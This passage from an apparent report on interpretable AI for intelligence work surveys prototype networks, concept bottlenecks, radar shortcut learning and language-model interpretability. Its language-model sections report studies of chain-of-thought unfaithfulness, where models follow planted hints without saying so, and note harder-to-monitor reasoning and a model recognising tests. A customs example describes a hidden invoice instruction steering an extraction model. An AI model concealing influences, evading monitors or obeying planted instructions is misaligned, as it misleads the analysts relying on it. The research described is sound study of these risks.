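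| Car ferry: funnel | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The landing ship scores 5.44 and the ferry 1.79, so the probability of a landing ship is 1/(1 + exp(1.79 − 5.44)), or 97 percent. The analyst looks at the matched patches and finds that the "gun" is a winch. A saliency map would have shown her only that the bow mattered. Without the winch match, the landing ship scores 3.04 and its probability falls to 78 percent.

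Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its vectors and prototypes together. Training penalises wrong answers, images that are far from every prototype of their own class, and images that are close to prototypes of other classes. The resulting prototypes are lists of numbers that may not match any real patch. The second stage therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so that the user can see a real patch. The third stage refits the final weights and pushes those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a ferry because it doesn't look like a landing ship".

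Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six different image networks and compared the accuracy of each version with that of the ordinary network. On birds, ProtoPNet ranged from 3.5 percentage points worse to 2.9 points better. On cars, it lost at most 3 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on birds to 84.8 percent, close to the best networks of the time. But the combined model has 30 prototypes for each of 200 species, or 6,000 before pruning. An analyst could check the strongest matches for one picture but couldn't learn the whole model.

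### Similar to the network, but not to the eye

The addition in step 4 is exact, and the analyst can check it by hand. She can't check d², because the numbers in the vectors have no stated meaning. Two patches may be close for a reason no person would notice.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examines prototypes that ProtoPNet learned from birds and everyday photographs, and reports a user study. It describes one prototype for a western grebe, a water bird, as "hardly understandable". Another covers part of a black body, which means little by itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method that explains what a match means. This method may help, but its explanations are post hoc, so someone has to check their faithfulness too.

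The location of a match can also mislead. In a deep network, the vector for one cell of the grid may depend on pixels far outside that cell. To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the picture and draws a box around the top 5 percent of values. The box might surround only a gun even if the vector also depends on the quay beside the ship.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. Whether the parts are meaningful depends on the people who look at them, and the evidence so far is mixed.

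Later versions are meant to give people less to check. *ProtoSolo* (2025) bases its decision on similarity to a single prototype. One match is easier to review than ten, but an analyst who rejects it has no other evidence from the network.

### Prototypes on satellite images

Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, tested the design on EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 small satellite images of Europe with ten types of land use. Each image has 13 spectral bands, from visible blue to short-wave infrared. They tried prototypes that covered all the bands together, as in ProtoPNet, and separate prototypes for each band:

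| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.5% |
| Prototypes across all bands | 93.2% |
| Separate prototypes for each band | 92.6% |
| Separate prototypes, starting from a trained network and retraining it | 91.7% |
| Separate prototypes, added to a trained network left unchanged | 87.0% |

Separate prototypes lower the network's score by about 2 points, but they can show which band a decision rests on. For one picture of a river, the best match came from a short-wave infrared band and contributed nearly twice as much as the next. Over the whole test set, matches for rivers and lakes came mostly from infrared bands, and matches for crops from red and infrared. This agrees with what specialists know about water and plants, so a network that relied on the wrong band would stand out. When Narayanan and Bergen added a band of random noise to a separate set of climate data, the network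 gave that band's prototypes weights near zero.

The last row is a warning for an agency that already owns a good network. Adding prototypes to it without retraining cost 7.5 points.

Telling a river from a pasture is also much easier than identifying a type of ship. *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images* (2025) uses prototypes for a task closer to intelligence work, labeling each pixel as car, building, tree and so on. The method's accuracy peaked at eight prototypes and fell slightly at 16, so a few prototypes can be enough. The paper says that nobody had worked on interpretability for this task, although the 2022 water-mapping paper had already addressed it.

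### How a concept bottleneck decides

A prototype network can show the analyst a patch but can't label it as a gun. A concept bottleneck can, because people choose and name its concepts before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed how to convert almost any image network to this form. They resize one layer to have one output per concept, train those outputs to match people's labels, and base the final decision only on those outputs.

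For the ship, an image network might give a helicopter deck a score of 0.9, a gun on the bow 0.8 and rows of lifeboats 0.1. The decision step could then be a short formula:

log-odds of a landing ship = −2 + 3 × deck + 3 × gun − 3 × lifeboats

This gives log-odds of −2 + 2.7 + 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.8, or a probability of 94 percent. The analyst sees that the supposed gun is a winch and changes the gun score from 0.8 to 0. The log-odds fall to 0.4 and the probability to 60 percent. She can see exactly how correcting a fact about the ship changes the result, as she could with the price in the customs table.

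Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model. An independent bottleneck learns the decision step from the true concepts. A sequential one trains the image network first and then learns the decision step from its predicted concepts. A joint one trains everything at once and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the final answer. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, they found these error rates:

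| Model | Species wrong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% |

On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential version needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the corrections came from recorded labels, and an analyst looking at a blurred picture would sometimes change a concept that was already right.

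Correcting a model's concepts doesn't always improve its answers. One joint model, trained mostly to get the final answer right, did slightly worse on the knee task after the researchers gave it the true concepts. An agency should therefore test the effect of corrections before relying on them.

Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training. On bird images, this method got 9 percent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottlenecks. If analysts want to reason about guns and helicopter decks, it is better to train the network with those concepts than to search for them afterwards.

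### Concept leakage

Suppose most of the training pictures of landing ships came from naval bases. The image network may learn to raise the "gun" score whenever a picture shows a naval quay, and the decision step will learn to treat that score as evidence of a naval base. The analyst sees "gun on the bow: 0.8" and believes it. If she sets the score to 0, she also unknowingly removes the evidence from the quay. This is called concept leakage, which means that the scores carry information about the answer that their names don't express.

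*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concept scores back to the picture and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues measured the problem in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues.

Much of it comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels to reduce errors, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network can then get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its labels, without using the wing in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with what people marked in individual pictures only about 82 percent of the time. A model that reported exactly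 what people marked would therefore score about 82 percent on the species labels, whereas the bottleneck models scored about 97 percent.

The researchers then trained classifiers on people's labels for each picture, without the image. The best got 37.5 percent of the species right, while common bottlenecks get more than 70 percent. Only one person labeled each picture, so the labels are noisy and 37.5 percent isn't a strict limit for a bottleneck that used only the labeled concepts. But the gap is large, and much of it disappeared when the researchers restricted the image network to small patches, which cut the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores from 72 to 43 percent.

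Even small patches did not ensure that a concept came from the right part of the bird, because the network used the head in place of the body, wings and tail. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which stores a whole vector for each concept. When they covered the part that a concept described, the concept's score barely changed.

Some leakage may be useful. If the list of concepts omits hull shape, a network that encodes it in the scores for other concepts will identify more ships. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but an analyst who wants to correct a concept needs to know what its score means.

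*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that limits how much information the concept scores can carry. With this penalty, accuracy on bird images rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. This encouraging result shows that the decision step uses correct concepts well, but not that the image network finds them in the right place.

These leakage measurements all come from bird photographs. An agency could repeat the covering test on its own pictures by painting out the gun and checking whether the "gun" score falls while the other scores stay about the same.

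### Where the concept labels come from

The bird collection has 11,788 pictures and 312 possible attributes, which makes about 3.7 million judgments. Its creators hired people online to make them, which an agency can't do with secret pictures. If cleared analysts labelled 20 concepts in 5,000 pictures at five seconds each, they would need about 140 hours. That seems manageable for one important target, but the work would have to be repeated for each new kind of target and perhaps for each new sensor. Labelling each type of ship once, instead of each picture, would take minutes, but it would risk the leakage found in the bird data.

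People also have to know which concepts to label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a fixed list of concepts is restrictive when the useful signs are local, mixed together, peculiar to one dataset or unknown in advance. An adversary's new aircraft could easily have signs missing from the list.

For some radar images, physics can supply the labels. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification*, used radar that records the polarisation of its echoes (the direction in which the waves vibrate). Established formulas divide the echo into surface scattering (typical of bare ground), double-bounce scattering (typical of walls) and volume scattering (typical of trees). A type counts as dominant if it makes up at least 40 percent of the total and leads the next by at least 10 points. For example, an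 area with 60 percent double-bounce, 25 percent surface and 15 percent volume scattering is labelled "double-bounce dominant". The researchers report satisfactory accuracy on several datasets, but their classes are types of land cover, such as water and dense city, rather than vehicles.

### Concepts from vision-language models

A vision-language model, trained on pictures and text together, can score an image for a concept using the concept's description, so nobody has to label images for that concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) uses one called CLIP. Most of the researchers work for Thales, a French defence company.

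Earlier bottlenecks of this kind often used dozens of concepts per class in a weighted sum, which few people could follow. Bénard and colleagues instead give each concept its own curve, as in the additive models for tabular data, and keep only a few concepts. They tested this on objects cut out of xView, a collection of overhead images, which they sorted into vehicles, aircraft and boats. They also used RESISC45, which has 45 types of scene. These are the percentages each method got right, with every class counting equally:

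| Concepts per class | xView, weighted sum | xView, curves | RESISC45, weighted sum | RESISC45, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.9 | 87.1 | 67.3 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 88.3 | 87.5 |

The curves help most when there are very few concepts, which is also when the model is easiest for an analyst to follow. They also gave fewer absurd reasons. On EuroSAT, the weighted sum treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake, and the curves didn't. When the researchers added irrelevant concepts containing leaked information, about half of the EuroSAT concepts used by a weighted sum of five concepts per class were irrelevant ones, while the curves used none of them. Leakage from outside the concept list can still occur.

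The comparison is between two kinds of bottleneck, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an ordinary network would add. On EuroSAT, the curves reached 90.0 percent accuracy with ten concepts. Narayanan and Bergen's ordinary network reached 94.5 percent, but it used all 13 spectral bands and was evaluated on a different test.

Bénard and colleagues also trained their bottleneck model to reproduce the labels of a black box that detects objects in xView. With ten concepts per class, the model agreed with the detector 93 percent of the time. If an agency uses the model's own labels, the concepts are the real reasons for them. If the agency keeps the detector's labels and displays the concepts beside them, the concepts are a post-hoc explanation that leads to a different label in about 7 percent of cases. Either way, the concepts do not explain why the detector found an object at a particular spot.

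A model can accurately show its reasons even when they are weak. The model labelled one tiny car a vehicle mainly because of the road around it and a "white blurry shape on darker background". An analyst who reads this can see that a car hidden in a field would lose the points the model gives for a road.

### Power plants and refineries

Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tried a task closer to intelligence work. They collected images of 800 industrial sites in the United States, India and China, including coal and nuclear power plants, oil refineries and steelworks. Each image covers about four square kilometres. For each possible concept, they prompt a multimodal language model with a question such as "Is a thin flare stack visible in this satellite image?" and record the probability it assigns to "yes". A facility's score is the average of these probabilities over its concepts.

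The researchers had good reason to use this probability instead of asking the model, Gemma 4, how sure it was. Gemma 4 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 98.7 percent of 35,200 answers. Its average was 0.934 for concepts it called present and 0.933 for those it called absent.

A chimney may occupy less than 0.4 percent of the image, so the program also zooms in. It divides the image into quarters, uses the model to select the most promising one, and repeats this until the crop suits the size of the concept. This takes at most five questions per concept, compared with 341 for checking every crop at every level. The final concept score is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the whole image and one quarter on the close-up.

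The table gives macro F1, which balances misses and false alarms in each class, as a percentage. The second dataset covers similar facilities in the United States, France and Russia.

| Model and question | 800 industrial sites | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, asked only about the facility's name | 70.4 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 4, asked about concepts | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.1, asked only about the facility's name | 90.1 | 78.7 |
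| Gemini 3.1, asked about concepts | 95.7 | 81.2 |

Here the version that shows its concepts was more accurate than the same model without them. Zooming accounted for little of the gain, since Gemma 4 already scored 78.6 with concepts and only the whole image. A bottleneck trained on labelled sites scored 84.5, better than Gemma 4, when its training included the country being tested, but only 68.2 when it didn't. Agencies often have few labelled pictures from the country that interests them most, so a model that needs none would be more useful to them.

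The concepts may still be less informative than they look, because the language model is a black box that could recognise a steelworks as a whole and then answer "yes" for every part a steelworks should have. Mondal and colleagues tested this by erasing parts from 90 images. Removing one part lowered the correct facility's score by an average of only 0.04, about the same as when they asked only about the facility's name. Removing three parts lowered it by 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the name alone. For steelworks, however, removing three parts lowered the score by just 0.06, so those scores hardly depended on the parts.

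Analysts can also edit the concepts in plain words. Some brick kilns in the researchers' data had switched to a cleaner "zigzag" design. When the researchers added signs of the new design to the descriptions, the average score for recognising the change at 100 such kilns rose from 0.34 to 0.73, without retraining. An agency could do the same when an adversary redesigns a missile base, if an analyst has worked out what the new design looks like.

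### Recognising tanks by the grass around them

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used MSTAR, a public US collection of such images with ten types of military vehicle, to test programs that recognise vehicles. Networks now score about 99 percent on it.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on the same images with the vehicle blanked out. Shaya did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle. These are the percentages of vehicles the networks identified:

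| What the image contained | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR | ATRNet-STAR, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Only the background | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A network can therefore identify nearly three-quarters of the military vehicles from a thin frame of ground around the place where each one stood. Researchers have known since 2004 that the background in MSTAR images reveals the type of vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that although all the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, the height, density and water content of the plants affect the radar echo. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, a network could identify the vehicle from the grass, but the details of how the images were collected aren't public.

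Tests at new locations are evidence that a network trained on whole images uses the background. Networks trained only on the vehicle did 8 points better there than networks trained on whole images, so the background had misled the whole-image networks. The bottom half of the table doesn't prove this, because Shaya trained separate networks for each row. Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when researchers removed the background from its test images. Removing the vehicle lowered accuracy only slightly more.

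Even the networks trained on the vehicle alone got 69 percent wrong in new locations, so the background is only part of the problem. Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was no more accurate on whole MSTAR images than a network first trained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 6 points more accurate than the other network, which suggests it had become better at using information from the ground.

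### Would a readable design have revealed the shortcut?

Shaya found the shortcut by blanking out parts of the image, a method that works on any network, and didn't test prototypes or concepts. A prototype network would have a fair chance of revealing the shortcut because it has to show the patches it relies on. If the best match for a tank were a patch of empty grass, an analyst should notice.

Chen and colleagues found that some of the prototypes their network learned from bird images showed background. They remove these automatically by looking for prototypes whose nearest patches come from several classes. That wouldn't work on MSTAR, because a patch of grass that identifies one type of vehicle has its nearest patches in a single class, so an analyst would have to look through the prototypes herself.

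A concept bottleneck could hide the shortcut. If the grass raises the score for "long gun barrel", the analyst sees a sensible reason for calling the vehicle a tank, but she can't see that the grass contributed. Thales's bottleneck partly avoids this problem by including the surroundings among its concepts, so the analyst can at least see when the road affects the classification.

Concepts can make a network less dependent on the background, though. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63 percent of test images, and the concept bottleneck models did so in 48 to 50 percent. The same wing colour appears in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which means the background is a poor predictor of it. This was an artificial test on birds, and the bottleneck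 models still made far more errors than on normal pictures.

Other researchers build radar classifiers that use features with a physical meaning. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) splits the image into components with a clear geometric meaning and feeds them into a single-layer classifier. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) also works from the parts of a target that scatter radar waves. An analyst can then see what kind of reflection influenced the classification. But the ground reflects radar too, so these designs need the same test with the vehicle removed.

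Shaya found another error that readable reasons might not expose. A vehicle's radar image changes with the radar's downward viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 60 degrees, where they identified 22.4 percent of the vehicles. When the training data also included 60-degree images of three-quarters of the vehicle types, accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9.0 percent. The networks misidentified 90 percent of those vehicles as types from the 60-degree training images.

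In a prototype network, this might appear as a close match between two patches that look alike only because the radar viewed both from the same angle. The angle of every image is recorded, and Shaya suggests comparing it with the angles in the training library for each type of vehicle and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

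## Can language models be interpretable, or only asked for reasons?

A large language model is the hardest kind of model to interpret, even though the words it processes have meanings, unlike the pixels in a radar image. It divides a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of weights, and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Even a small model may have 8 billion weights, and none of them has a meaning of its own. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 250 years to work out a single token.

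The customs score has four fixed inputs and one output. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so nobody can list its inputs in a table. Writing a 500-word assessment takes perhaps 700 predictions, each depending on the earlier ones.

Intelligence agencies are adopting these models anyway. In a speech reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but Ellis said they wouldn't do the analysts' thinking. That division may be hard to maintain,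 since the key judgments are a report's main conclusions. The NSA also wants help with large collections of data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that AI will do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster".

Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that US intelligence has adopted. She writes that analysts must constantly evaluate both how intelligence was produced and whether it is accurate. The obvious way to find out how a language model produced a draft is to ask the model.

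### Asking for reasons

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They predict the answer partly from this text, so the reasoning isn't purely a post-hoc explanation. But the answer can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

Researchers test for this by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic found that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

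*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 academic questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an earlier answer and supposedly leaked information. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge the earlier answer (35.5 percent) and the professor's opinion (53.9 percent).

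An analyst may see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), keyword searches of both texts gave these results for 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

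Reading only the answers would have revealed the hint in a third of the cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it, although 93 percent of its reasoning texts did. Young hypothesizes that this gap is a side effect of training that rewards only a correct final answer, and that it is not deliberate deception.

The percentages are rough because some of the keywords were ordinary words, such as "source" and "pattern", that could appear for other reasons. The search would also miss a paraphrase. Young has also found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

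*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of such tests and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account may still be accurate in what it includes. The paper also warns that mentioning the hint doesn't prove it influenced the answer, since a model may bring it up only while checking its answer at the end.

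Both points are fair, but an omission can still mislead an analyst. Suppose she asks who was behind an attack, and her request includes the ambassador's view that it was the interior ministry. The model names the ministry and cites three reports, but not the ambassador's view. All three reports may be relevant, but she would still want to know whether the ambassador's view influenced the answer. She can find out without trusting the model's reasoning by running the question 20 times with the ambassador's view and 20 times without it. If the model names the ministry 18 times with it and 7 times without it, the view influenced the answer. However, she can only test for influences she has thought of.

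Written reasoning is still worth reading because it may reveal an error, such as a wrong date or an overlooked report. But it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The hint tests above used older models, so the rates they found may not apply to the newest ones.

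### Models built to be read

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, as concept bottlenecks do for images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to text. Its models were competitive with black boxes at classifying text, and sometimes better. The paper also presents a model that generates text, in which some units represent named concepts that a user can monitor or adjust.

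The 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* is more cautious, finding that bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they may discard useful information that isn't on the list of concepts. Another design, Codebook Features, restricts a network's internal states to a fixed vocabulary and needs no human labels, but its published results come from fairly small models and a few tasks.

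A more radical approach is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. They could trace the whole mechanism for some simple tasks. For example, to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, one part of the network detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later step copies that type to the end. But these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody could currently build a useful analyst's assistant this way.

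The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on randomised networks, is one of the model's developers.

1. Before training, a separate program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections". It then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.
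2. The model learned to fill in masked tokens. Its last stage before the output expresses the network's internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder.
3. The score of each possible output token y is therefore an exact sum:

score(y) = Σ (contribution of each concept to y) + remainder

Suppose the model writes "missile" with a score of 6.0, made up of 2.8 from "weapons procurement", 1.7 from "rocketry", 0.6 from "shipping" and a remainder of 0.9. If an analyst removes "weapons procurement", the score falls to 3.2.

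She can also mask a word in her question and see how the output changes. This is a better test than SHAP's use of crates that don't exist, because Steerling-8B saw masked words throughout its training. Finally, she can retrieve the training texts that the model represents as most similar to its output. If a claim about a missile programme most resembles passages from thrillers, she has a reason to doubt it. But Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

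Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the design that makes the model readable and its lighter training. The team's smaller models, trained with and without the concept stage, give a cleaner comparison. The concept stage worsened their performance by a small, constant amount over a thousandfold range of computing power. The stage takes up 4 percent of Steerling-8B's weights, and the team calculates that it would take up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's, though nobody has yet built such a model at that size.

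The analyst can follow only the last stage. Everything before it is an ordinary network, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. They also acknowledge that concept leakage can occur, for example if the "sports" concept also carries information about gender. Concepts are also mostly topics. If the model outputs that a coup is "likely", the analyst may learn that "military politics" contributed to the word. But the same topic would probably have contributed to "unlikely", and she needs to know why the model produced one rather than the other.

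### Reading ordinary models from inside

Agencies mostly have to choose among models that were not designed to be readable, so it matters whether researchers can read them anyway. One method is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in the network's internal activity. Madsen and colleagues object that a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. They also cite findings that sparse autoencoders learn different features when trained from different random starting points, and that random versions match trained ones on some measures. Guide Labs is promoting a rival approach, but independent researchers share the concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends its warning about random networks even to causal analyses, which change a network's activity and observe the effect.

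Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into meaningful parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

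Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description in words, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

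Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this, and other methods supported the finding. An agency might use the method to look for traces of the ambassador's opinion. The agency would need access to the model's internal numbers, which a vendor may not provide, but the researchers have released trained versions of the method for popular open models.

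These descriptions are post-hoc explanations, and the training does not directly reward faithfulness. The two copies could in principle come to use wording that helps the second one reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying a network's own neurons. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate directions. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, about 90 percent of these directions had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In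 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. If it is right, large networks may be close to decomposable in Lipton's sense. They would still be far from simulatable, because a person would have to follow how a vast number of neurons combine to produce each word.

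The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses and count opacity against a bid. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. A buyer would have to compare Steerling-8B's exact sums with another vendor's approximate descriptions, with no common scale for the two.

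### A language model that reads and a points table that decides

An agency can avoid part of the problem by using the language model only to extract stated facts from documents and a transparent model to make the decision from those facts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) belongs to a line of research that combines language models with simple predictors in this way. A related method, Faithful CoT, uses a language model to translate a question into a computer program, which then produces the answer. Young notes that the program's steps are faithful by construction, but that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

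Suppose the customs unit receives a file on a new crate, with an invoice, an extract from a company register, a shipping document and some emails. The language model has to find the facts for the four rows of the points table and copy the words that support each fact. An ordinary program divides the declared value by the weight and looks up the usual price, so the language model does no arithmetic.

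| Sign | Words copied from the file | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price less than half the usual price | "2,400 kg, total value $4,800" | Yes | 3 |
| Goods on an export-control list | "Industrial bearings" | No | 0 |
| Company less than six months old | "Registered 14 May 2026" | Yes | 2 |
| Two or more free-trade zones | None | Not stated | 0 |

The total is 5, which means a risk of 50 percent. The analyst checks the register and finds on the next line that the company was renewing a registration from 2009, so she removes two points. The quoted words were in the file, so a program that checked quotations against it would have missed the error.

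She then looks at the shipping document, which lists stops at Jebel Ali and Colón. Both ports have large free-trade zones, but the document doesn't mention the zones, and the points table treated "not stated" as "no". Adding the missing point brings the total to 4 and the risk to 27 percent. The unit could prevent this error by having the language model extract only the port names and letting a program look them up.

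The description of the goods may be the most serious problem. If the smuggler lied on the invoice and the bearings are a controlled type, the correct total is 6 and the risk is 73 percent. The language model copied the description perfectly, so no improvement in extraction would fix the error.

One of the emails also asks the packers to remove the serial numbers. An experienced officer would find that alarming, but the table has no row for it, so it doesn't affect the score. This is the loss of information that the survey found in concept bottlenecks. The unit could add a free-text field for anything unusual, as long as an officer reads it and it adds no points automatically.

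Leakage is possible here too. A language model that sees the whole file may answer "yes" to a doubtful question because the rest of the file looks suspicious, just as one model recognised steelworks without depending much on their parts. Showing it only the document each question concerns would reduce this risk. A smuggler could also hide an instruction in an invoice, telling the language model to report an old company and a normal price. Requiring answers in a fixed form limits what such an instruction can do, but it could still produce a false "no", which would be enough for the smuggler.

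A small error rate can produce many wrong scores across many files. Suppose 1,000 crates have a low price, an established buyer and no other sign, so that each should score 3 points. If the language model mistakes 3 percent of the buyers for new companies, 30 of these crates will score 5. The table will give them a risk of 50 percent when their real risk is 12 percent. The unit should therefore test the table's calibration on facts that the language model extracted, even if it fitted the points to facts that clerks had checked.

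The design is attractive because officers can check the language model's answers without opening any crates. Looking up a company's founding date in the register takes a minute. If officers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. They should do this separately for each language and type of document, because a model that misreads one country's register may misread it every time.

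The design works only when the documents state the facts that matter. Documents about a foreign government are unlikely to state whether its president will order an invasion. An analyst has to infer that from many pieces of evidence, some contradictory, and a four-row points table can't represent that inference.

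## Can an analyst's own reasoning be written down as a model?

An analyst can write down this kind of inference as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain propositions whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. Each proposition, such as "the site is a weapons plant", is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects how probable the second is. Each node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows needs only a starting probability, called a prior. The numbers can come from data, but people can supply the numbers when there are no past cases to learn from.

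### Two reports about one site

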